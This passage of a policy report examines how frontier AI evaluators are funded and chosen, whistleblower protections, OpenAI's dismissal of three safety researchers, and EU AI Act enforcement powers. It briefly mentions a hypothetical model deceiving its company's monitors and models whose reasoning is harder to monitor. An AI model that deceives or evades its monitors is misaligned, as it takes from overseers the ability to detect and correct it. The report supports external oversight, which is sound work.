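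The company's freedom to choose its evaluators makes all these pressures worse. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves the individual members of an assessor's team and sets different terms for each organisation. Evaluators know that OpenAI could turn them down for being too critical, even if it never does.

Goodfire, the interpretability start-up among OpenAI's four assessors, has several of these ties. Anthropic joined its $50 million funding round in April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, relaying a report by The Information, adds that Altman joined the talks and that Anthropic's investment was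 $1 million. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought selling to several developers would be worth more in the long run.

OpenAI recently tried to buy Goodfire, its assessor. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, owns part of Goodfire, and Goodfire hopes to sell tools to both developers. Anthropic's stake is too small to matter much. The hope of future sales matters more, because a developer is unlikely to buy tools from a company that has just embarrassed it. These conflicts of interest don't make Goodfire's research bad, and Goodfire is well placed to help OpenAI's own researchers find faults. But its work is closer to a supplier's than an auditor's, so OpenAI should not count it as independent verification.

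### How much money and how many people

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to Formosa Deportiva. METR's yearly budget has probably grown less than these figures suggest, because donors often spread a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an earlier gift of about $17 million.

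AVERI is much smaller. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn reported in January 2026 that it had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million target, which was meant to cover 14 staff for two years. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money. The donors include several current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives, and the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain from wider auditing.

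| Organisation | Latest figure | Main source of money | Tie to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million committed in six months | Donors | Free use of models; needs access |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 | Donors | Some donors work for developers; offers of free use |
| Faculty (Accenture) | At least $1 billion expected from each of Anthropic and Accenture over five years | Anthropic and Accenture | Parent company sells services based on Claude |
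| Goodfire | $150 million raised in February 2026, at a $1.25 billion valuation | Investors | Anthropic owns shares; OpenAI considered buying it |
| LMArena | Annualised sales of over $30 million in December 2025 | Investors and customers | Sells evaluations to companies it ranks |

The Goodfire figures come from SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose headline understates the funding round. LMArena ranks models by users' preferences and does not audit safety, but it reached that sales rate less than four months after launching its paid service, which shows how quickly a market for paid evaluation can grow (LMArena, 2026).

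METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction, but this rule doesn't cover the developers' investors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He has a point about the investors. Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn led its 2021 funding round and that Eric Schmidt took part. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which is Schmidt's philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which largely directs Tallinn's giving.

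The donations are a much weaker tie than a fee, because Anthropic's managers cannot cancel them. METR also said publicly in May that an Anthropic risk report did not support its own conclusion, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. Donors who give because they fear AI may even push an evaluator towards alarming findings. Readers should know about ties that could bias an evaluator in either direction.

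The evaluators have far fewer staff than the developers. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, Vals AI has grown from eight to roughly 30 this year, and AVERI had seven when it launched, while OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands. Money alone won't close the gap soon, since Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding.

### Five ways to pay

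**The audited company pays.** This is normal in financial auditing. It puts the cost on whoever creates the risk, and funding grows with the industry, but it gives auditors a reason to keep clients happy. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed within a year.

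Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a large auditor isn't safe from this pressure. Enron mattered enormously to the partners in Houston who ran the account, and they were the ones making the judgments. The same could be true of whoever manages Accenture's relationship with Anthropic. (Accenture was itself once Andersen's consulting arm. It broke away in 2000.)

Koivula and Tlaie propose a levy of 0.05% on each leading developer's capital spending on general-purpose AI. The money would go into a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. In 2025 they estimated that each company would owe $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The amount would rise with spending, so a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. The fund would have no reason to please any one developer, but it might want to please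 developers as a group, particularly if it relied on voluntary contributions.

American bank supervision had a similar problem because the Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the banks it supervised, and banks had some freedom to choose their supervisor. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the agency in 2007. A Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. A levy on AI developers to fund evaluation should therefore be compulsory, and the amount a developer owes should not depend on which evaluator it gets.

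A government examiner has no client to lose, but may have to please ministers and usually earns less than the people they examine. Governments already fund some private evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute is among METR's supporters, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. Public money removes the commercial conflict of interest but does not supply expertise. According to its inspector general, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff over 16 years and still failed to uncover his fraud.

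Philanthropy can fund effective oversight. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit funded largely by foundation grants, published road tests it had commissioned from West Virginia University, in which one Volkswagen diesel emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's software had recognised official laboratory tests and cut emissions only while they were running. But the researchers could obtain the cars without Volkswagen's permission, and the company confessed only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. A philanthropic evaluator of unreleased AI models has neither that access nor the backing of regulators who can withhold approval. Donors can also lose interest, and Koivula and Tlaie consider their support too unpredictable to sustain an industry of assessors.

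**Insurers pay.** An insurer that covers the damage wants to know the true risk. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. American car insurers fund crash tests for the same reason, and carmakers redesign cars to do well in them.

Insurance could probably pay for audits of everyday AI harms before long, but not for checks on catastrophic ones. Boilers and cars fail often and independently enough for insurers to learn what each failure costs. A serious AI failure could affect thousands of customers at once, and there is no long record of claims. Policies also cap payouts, so an insurer that will pay no more than $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Some insurers have asked regulators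 for permission to exclude AI risks altogether, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

### Private auditors or government examiners

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, under a public supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB, a nonprofit, in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Those companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The AI supervisor would write audit standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

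Supporters of private auditing argue that governments shouldn't have to supply all the expertise, staff and speed that AI auditing needs. Brundage adds that an AI equivalent of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could pay better than a government department while staying democratically accountable. Private auditors can also specialise and try different methods, so one may catch what another misses, whereas a single government office might make the same mistake at every company.

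In 2023 the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed, meaning that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is presumably lower. Without these inspections, investors would not have known about the problem, but two decades of supervision had not solved it.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a worse precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In a 2016 Boeing survey, according to a House committee, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work perceived potential undue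 pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve the people whom aircraft designers select for this work, whereas OpenAI approves its own evaluators. The comparison is imperfect because METR and Apollo staff are not OpenAI employees.

Direct government examination can also fail, even in banking, which Anthropic took as its model. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase's London traders lost more than $6 billion while one regulator had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners and that they had missed warning signs.

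JPMorgan then had about 260,000 employees, or one of those examiners for every 4,000. At that ratio, METR's six people would be enough for a company of 24,000, so headcount alone doesn't support the complaint that six is too few for Anthropic. Jacob Krell, who made the complaint in Global Security Mag, also pointed out that bank examiners rotate and follow processes established over decades. The law also requires banks to file standard reports. METR has to invent many of its measurements as it goes, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

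For most technical work, private auditors under public supervision look like the better choice for now, because most of the qualified people outside the developers already work for private organisations. Government institutes should keep the tests that need classified knowledge of weapons. But an AI supervisor would have only a handful of evaluators to oversee, whereas the PCAOB supervises a large profession. Regulators find it hard to punish a firm they can't replace. In 2005, with only four large accounting firms left after Andersen's fall, the Justice Department settled with KPMG for selling illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial. Withdrawing METR's accreditation today would stop much of the deepest checking. A supervisor therefore needs more evaluators to supervise, and enough technical staff to repeat part of an audit itself.

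### Safeguards that could start now

Evaluators could disclose their conflicts without waiting for a law. Each report could list fees, the value of free computing, shares, other business with the developer, recent takeover talks, and team members who used to work for the developer. METR says it uses its reports to disclose any conflicts it couldn't remove. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists the donor, date and amount of every gift of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

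OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Epoch said its contract had prevented an earlier announcement, and conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. An evaluator could refuse any contract that bars it from disclosing who is paying.

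Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, so Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. Congress adopted a similar rule for banking after the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank went to work for the bank, barring senior examiners from taking such jobs for a year. Cooling-off periods should also cover staff of the bodies that supervise auditors. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB, the US regulator that inspects audit firms, and got confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other misconduct.

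A strict ban on hiring from developers would hurt evaluators that are already short of staff, since nearly everyone who understands frontier training learned it at a developer. It would be more practical to let METR hire a former Anthropic researcher straight away but keep that person off Anthropic's assessments for at least a year, and longer if they still own Anthropic shares. METR already has the internal separation this requires. Clubic reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

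Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer would probably do the most for independence, and an experiment with pollution auditors supports this. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and retested some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a violating factory as compliant, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the lottery alone achieved.

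Frontier AI has too few evaluators to assign them by lottery, and a random draw might pick people with the wrong expertise, such as biologists to inspect a training run. A developer could instead let an outside body, such as a pooled fund or a government institute, choose the evaluator, and keep only a right to object on stated grounds such as a security risk. It could try this with one assessment next year. Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating assessors after a set period, as Britain does with the auditors of listed companies, but an evaluator needs months to learn a developer's systems, and that knowledge is lost with each rotation.

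Accreditation would help an outside body know which evaluators it could safely choose. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, so that an organisation could qualify to test cyber capabilities but not biological ones. Licensing also has political support, and California has adopted a version. But evaluators shouldn't run the scheme alone. Before the PCAOB existed, large accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review weeks after Enron went bankrupt. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include AVERI, wrote the AEF-1 standard, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". The forum could reasonably draft the rules, but someone outside it should decide which evaluators have broken them.

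## Protection for employees and researchers who disclose evidence

An evaluator has to know what to ask for, however it is chosen and paid. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The Democrats also wrote that OpenAI omitted the warnings from its 31 August reply to an earlier congressional letter. An outsider would have needed to know about the warnings to ask for a record of them.

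Employees can tell evaluators about logs the evaluators didn't know existed, or about a test that a manager cancelled after a bad first result. Outsiders would struggle to discover such a test because it left no final result to request. Some employees hold a grudge, so evaluators should use their claims mainly to find evidence.

### Contracts that keep staff quiet

Developers have real secrets to protect, but the confidentiality agreements they make employees sign become a problem when they also cover safety failures. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press exposed it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator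 Schatz, the company was later asked to describe its non-retaliation policies and say to whom its whistleblower channels report.

In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they were concerned about were not yet regulated. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR or Apollo would fit that last description. More than two years later, an employee who confides in either still takes a serious risk.

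### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives that date, which is when The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Other outlets say only that the dismissals happened that week.

Korbak worked on keeping models' chains of thought readable enough to monitor, and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also took part in that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. All three voiced their criticism openly. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak wrote "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

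The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that developers should avoid models that reason for longer but write down fewer of their steps. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI and by August had helped write a similar one. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

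Greenblatt was also analysing the Hugging Face logs for METR. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak had objected inside OpenAI that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had switched on disappearing messages in their chats with him. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate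 meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. (The company had other reasons to be nervous. The Free Press Journal reports that a few weeks earlier police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting room.)

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public response on the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies the company was still writing | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the sole reason |
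| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared company intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed | Nothing specific to him |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | It had no problem with the access itself |

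OpenAI said in a 9 October statement, reproduced in The Indian Express (2026), that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

OpenAI's comments to reporters are hard to reconcile. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* paraphrases the company as telling NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the problem. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct to Fortune without linking the firings to METR. OpenAI has not said publicly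 what information the three mishandled or who received it. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, declined to comment to NPR on the firings.

### What the researchers asked for, and what they got

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leadership, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to two advisory groups and to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees the company's most important safety decisions. (The committee's job and its first chair, Zico Kolter, are described in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).)

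They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and not to use their dismissal as a reason to retreat from it. They wanted the company to stop developing anything that made frontier models harder to monitor. They also urged it to keep letting staff talk openly with outside safety groups and to write clear rules for such contact "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

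On 7 October, the day before the letter became public, a research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI promised to embed assessors and accepted that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment that includes OpenAI, but it did not supply the rules. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, and he called clear rules "a key early test".

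The company has since passed part of that test. The three had feared that it would cut METR off, but Mowshowitz reports that its November agreements include METR. Its terms with Apollo also tell staff what is and isn't allowed, although the rule on unapproved contacts is restrictive.

Politicians have had less success. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI is not publicly known to have answered, and members of the minority party cannot compel it to.

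### What the public record supports

Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right. OpenAI fired three people whose jobs involved contact with outside safety groups, and it confirms that their use of Signal was one reason. Most of the other claims are unproven. The researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext, but they can't show what OpenAI's managers were thinking. OpenAI says it has evidence of serious misconduct but hasn't shown it to anyone outside the company. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule in good faith and managers enforced it harshly because they found the researchers troublesome.

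Documents could settle much of this, including the policies in force in August, the authorisation Balesni says he received, and Wang's request to have her email access removed. OpenAI presumably holds all of them and could, without publishing any secrets, let an outside lawyer read them and report whether they support the dismissals.

The chats may be harder to recover. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. That may be so, but using them was an unfortunate choice for someone handling a sensitive investigation, because the deleted messages might have cleared him. The researchers say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled, which was just as unfortunate, because the company wants people to believe it had good reasons.

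OpenAI's history explains some of the suspicion. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The case is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it is not evidence of what Korbak, Balesni or Wang did.

For overseers, the effect of the firings on other OpenAI employees matters more than who was right. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying so, and their claims are hard to confirm because frightened employees rarely give interviews. But even if OpenAI acted fairly, an employee who can't tell which conversation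 got Korbak fired will sensibly avoid all such conversations. Anthropic's staff have less to guess about because they may tell METR anything outside a few set categories.

### Whom the law protects

Suppose an engineer on a developer's safety team learns that a model has been deceiving the company's monitors during real work. She believes the company broke the law by not reporting this to the state. She tells a private evaluator who works in the building, and the company fires her for it.

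If the engineer works in California, the most relevant law is SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires certain frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state (Fortune, 2025), and it forbids them to punish employees for disclosing certain dangers or to prevent such disclosures by contract. The law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it covers the engineer but not a colleague in sales who saw the same evidence.

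She also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Her belief about the missing report would probably satisfy the first condition.

California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem, but not to an outside evaluator. The state's general whistleblower statute covers all employees who report suspected violations of law, but it would not protect an employee who disclosed evidence to an evaluator either. Commenting on the OpenAI case, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that disclosure to an outside safety organisation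 is "not protected by any law that I'm aware of" (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

An employee who confides in an evaluator is in a stronger position if she told her manager first. If the company fires her, she would have to show that her report to the manager contributed to the dismissal, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But the company could cite her conversation with the evaluator as that evidence, which can weaken her case even though her report to the manager is protected.

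The distinction between internal and outside disclosures also matters for Korbak, who says he believes OpenAI fired him for warning colleagues that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Internal warnings can be protected if they reach the right person and describe a serious enough danger. He might therefore have a better claim than Bullock's comment about outside disclosures suggests, though he would have to prove that the warnings contributed to his dismissal.

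The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. It would address the complaint in the 2024 open letter, since it covers a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger even if the company has broken no law. It would still not protect the engineer's conversation with the evaluator.

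The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool, but would struggle to enforce European employment rights if dismissed in California.

An engineer in Paris who told only the evaluator would probably be unprotected too. The directive protects some disclosures to the public, for example when authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent, but a confidential conversation isn't public. However, the directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed its evaluator, the engineer's conversation would count as an internal report.

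| | California: SB 53 | Federal: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU: whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposed | In force; covers AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors and former staff |
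| Protected recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Internal channels, national authorities, EU bodies; the public in some cases |
| Remedies | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Complaint to the Labor Department, then court; reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Set by national law; compensation, interim relief, and the employer must justify the dismissal |
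| Telling a private evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel |

Lawmakers could add evaluators to the list, but Bullock thinks disclosures to outside safety organisations probably shouldn't be protected. There is a decent case for his view, because private groups answer to no electorate and anybody can found one and call it a safety organisation. Protecting disclosures to all of them would make secrets very hard to keep.

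The risk of a leak is a much weaker objection to protecting employees who disclose evidence to embedded evaluators. The developer has already let these evaluators into the building and bound them to confidentiality, so telling them about a safety failure adds little to that risk. Lawmakers could protect only disclosures to these evaluators, and developers could do the same now in their own policies.

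Until one of them does, the engineer would be wise to report the failure in writing to her manager or the attorney general before she speaks to an evaluator. She can also consult a lawyer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

### Researchers outside the company

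People who test public models without an agreement with the developer can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, even though some safety research consists of such attempts. According to an article by the film artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus, the image generator Midjourney banned Southen when he reported that it was producing near-copies of film scenes, then banned him again after he opened a new account.

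*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), asks developers to give legal and technical protection to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers and not to suspend their accounts, because a promise not to sue is little use to a researcher who can't log in. To stop developers from favouring friendly researchers, universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, and researchers could appeal against bans.

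Some developers have adopted limited protections for outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI extended its legal promise to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of their paper, though the promise's scope remained unclear. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. Signatories commit to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing models and publishing findings under set conditions. But each developer decides who meets its criteria for access, so the code does little for researchers who have only an ordinary account.

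Bounty programs can authorize researchers to test a model but bar them from disclosing what they find. When OpenAI invited researchers in 2025 to break its safeguards against biological misuse, it required them to keep their prompts and findings confidential.

Critics worry that a safe harbour would also shelter misuse. A request for help in growing a pathogen looks the same whether it comes from a biologist testing the safeguards or from a terrorist, and a blanket promise never to ban anyone would give the terrorist unlimited attempts. For subjects that dangerous, developers should vet researchers beforehand. That danger doesn't justify banning someone who tests whether a model misrepresents its sources. A safe harbour doesn't require the model to answer dangerous requests, so the developer can block them all and leave the researcher's account open.

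Leaks are a smaller problem with outside researchers than with employees, because outside researchers can find only what a customer could find. The risk is that they publish a working attack before the developer has fixed the flaw. As with evaluators' reports, a fixed period for repairs before publication removes most of this risk, and software companies have long used one.

But a developer's promise can't bind anyone else. If a researcher's test agent breaks into another company's server, that company can still sue and a prosecutor can bring charges.

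## What public authorities can legally demand

A private evaluator sees only what the developer has agreed to show, but a public authority can demand more if a statute allows it. The statutes in force in early December 2026 differ widely. The European Commission can order a developer to provide access to a model's weights. California can require a developer to publish its safety policy and report serious incidents, but its AI safety law gives no one the right to test a model. The British and American testing institutes have more testing experience than any regulator but no legal power to demand anything from developers.

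### The European procedure, step by step

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office does most of the work, usually in this order:

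1. The AI Office talks to the developer informally. The European Commission calls such dialogues a "first tool of choice", but the law lets it skip them.
2. It sends an information request under *Article 91* of the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer has to supply and by when, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer has to reply.
3. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member states. It can also go straight to an evaluation to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.
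4. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If the developer offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
5. The Commission can impose a fine under *Article 101* if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Refusing information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a required measure are all grounds. The maximum is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

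For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine is €600 million. That makes refusal a poor choice for most developers, though one that expected to earn far more from a model might be tempted to refuse and pay.

The Commission set out the details of evaluations and fines in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation gives the Commission better terms than evaluators working under contract have. The Commission can require access to source code, weights and the machines that host the model, and can inspect and change the state of the system while using it. The access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Altman promised this in September, but OpenAI has not delivered it. The developer must not impose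 technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what its examiners do, a right that a private evaluator working on a company laptop does not have.

A developer can object in writing to an outside expert the Commission appoints, but it can't veto the appointment. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo, which both have such contracts and are among the few outsiders to have examined a frontier developer from the inside. The rule doesn't exclude them automatically, so the Commission could still decide that their experience outweighs the conflict of interest.

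Before the Commission fines a developer, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

All this would be too slow in an emergency, so the regulation also allows urgent interim orders, including one that keeps a model off the European market. To issue one, the Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. But none of the four articles listed above mentions interim orders, so a developer might well argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not contain.

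Article 92 gives the Commission no express right to enter a developer's offices, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus gave it one in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments put the AI Office in sole charge of supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ChatGPT is one such system. The amendments let the AI Office inspect premises and impose periodic penalties on companies that don't comply, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It can also interview people during an inspection. The AI Office could therefore enter an OpenAI office to inspect ChatGPT, but probably not to inspect an unreleased research model. It could not enter an office in San Francisco without OpenAI's consent, because the EU has no power to conduct searches in the United States.

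### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he represents developers before the AI Office and saw the process first-hand.

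Some requests covered security, independent evaluation and how developers monitor models already on the market. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mondaq reports that this second group included more than 30 companies, while Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security. If Mondaq is right, far fewer companies had to answer questions about safety than the total suggests.

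Mätzler writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". That title could mislead a developer, because the amended Act has two kinds of request for AI systems and lets companies ignore the "simple" kind. For general-purpose models, Article 91 makes no such distinction, and a developer that doesn't reply can be fined.

In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German outlet Heise. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests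 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). These requests are the second of five steps the Commission can take, and it has not publicly ordered access to a model, opened proceedings for a fine or restricted a model's sale.

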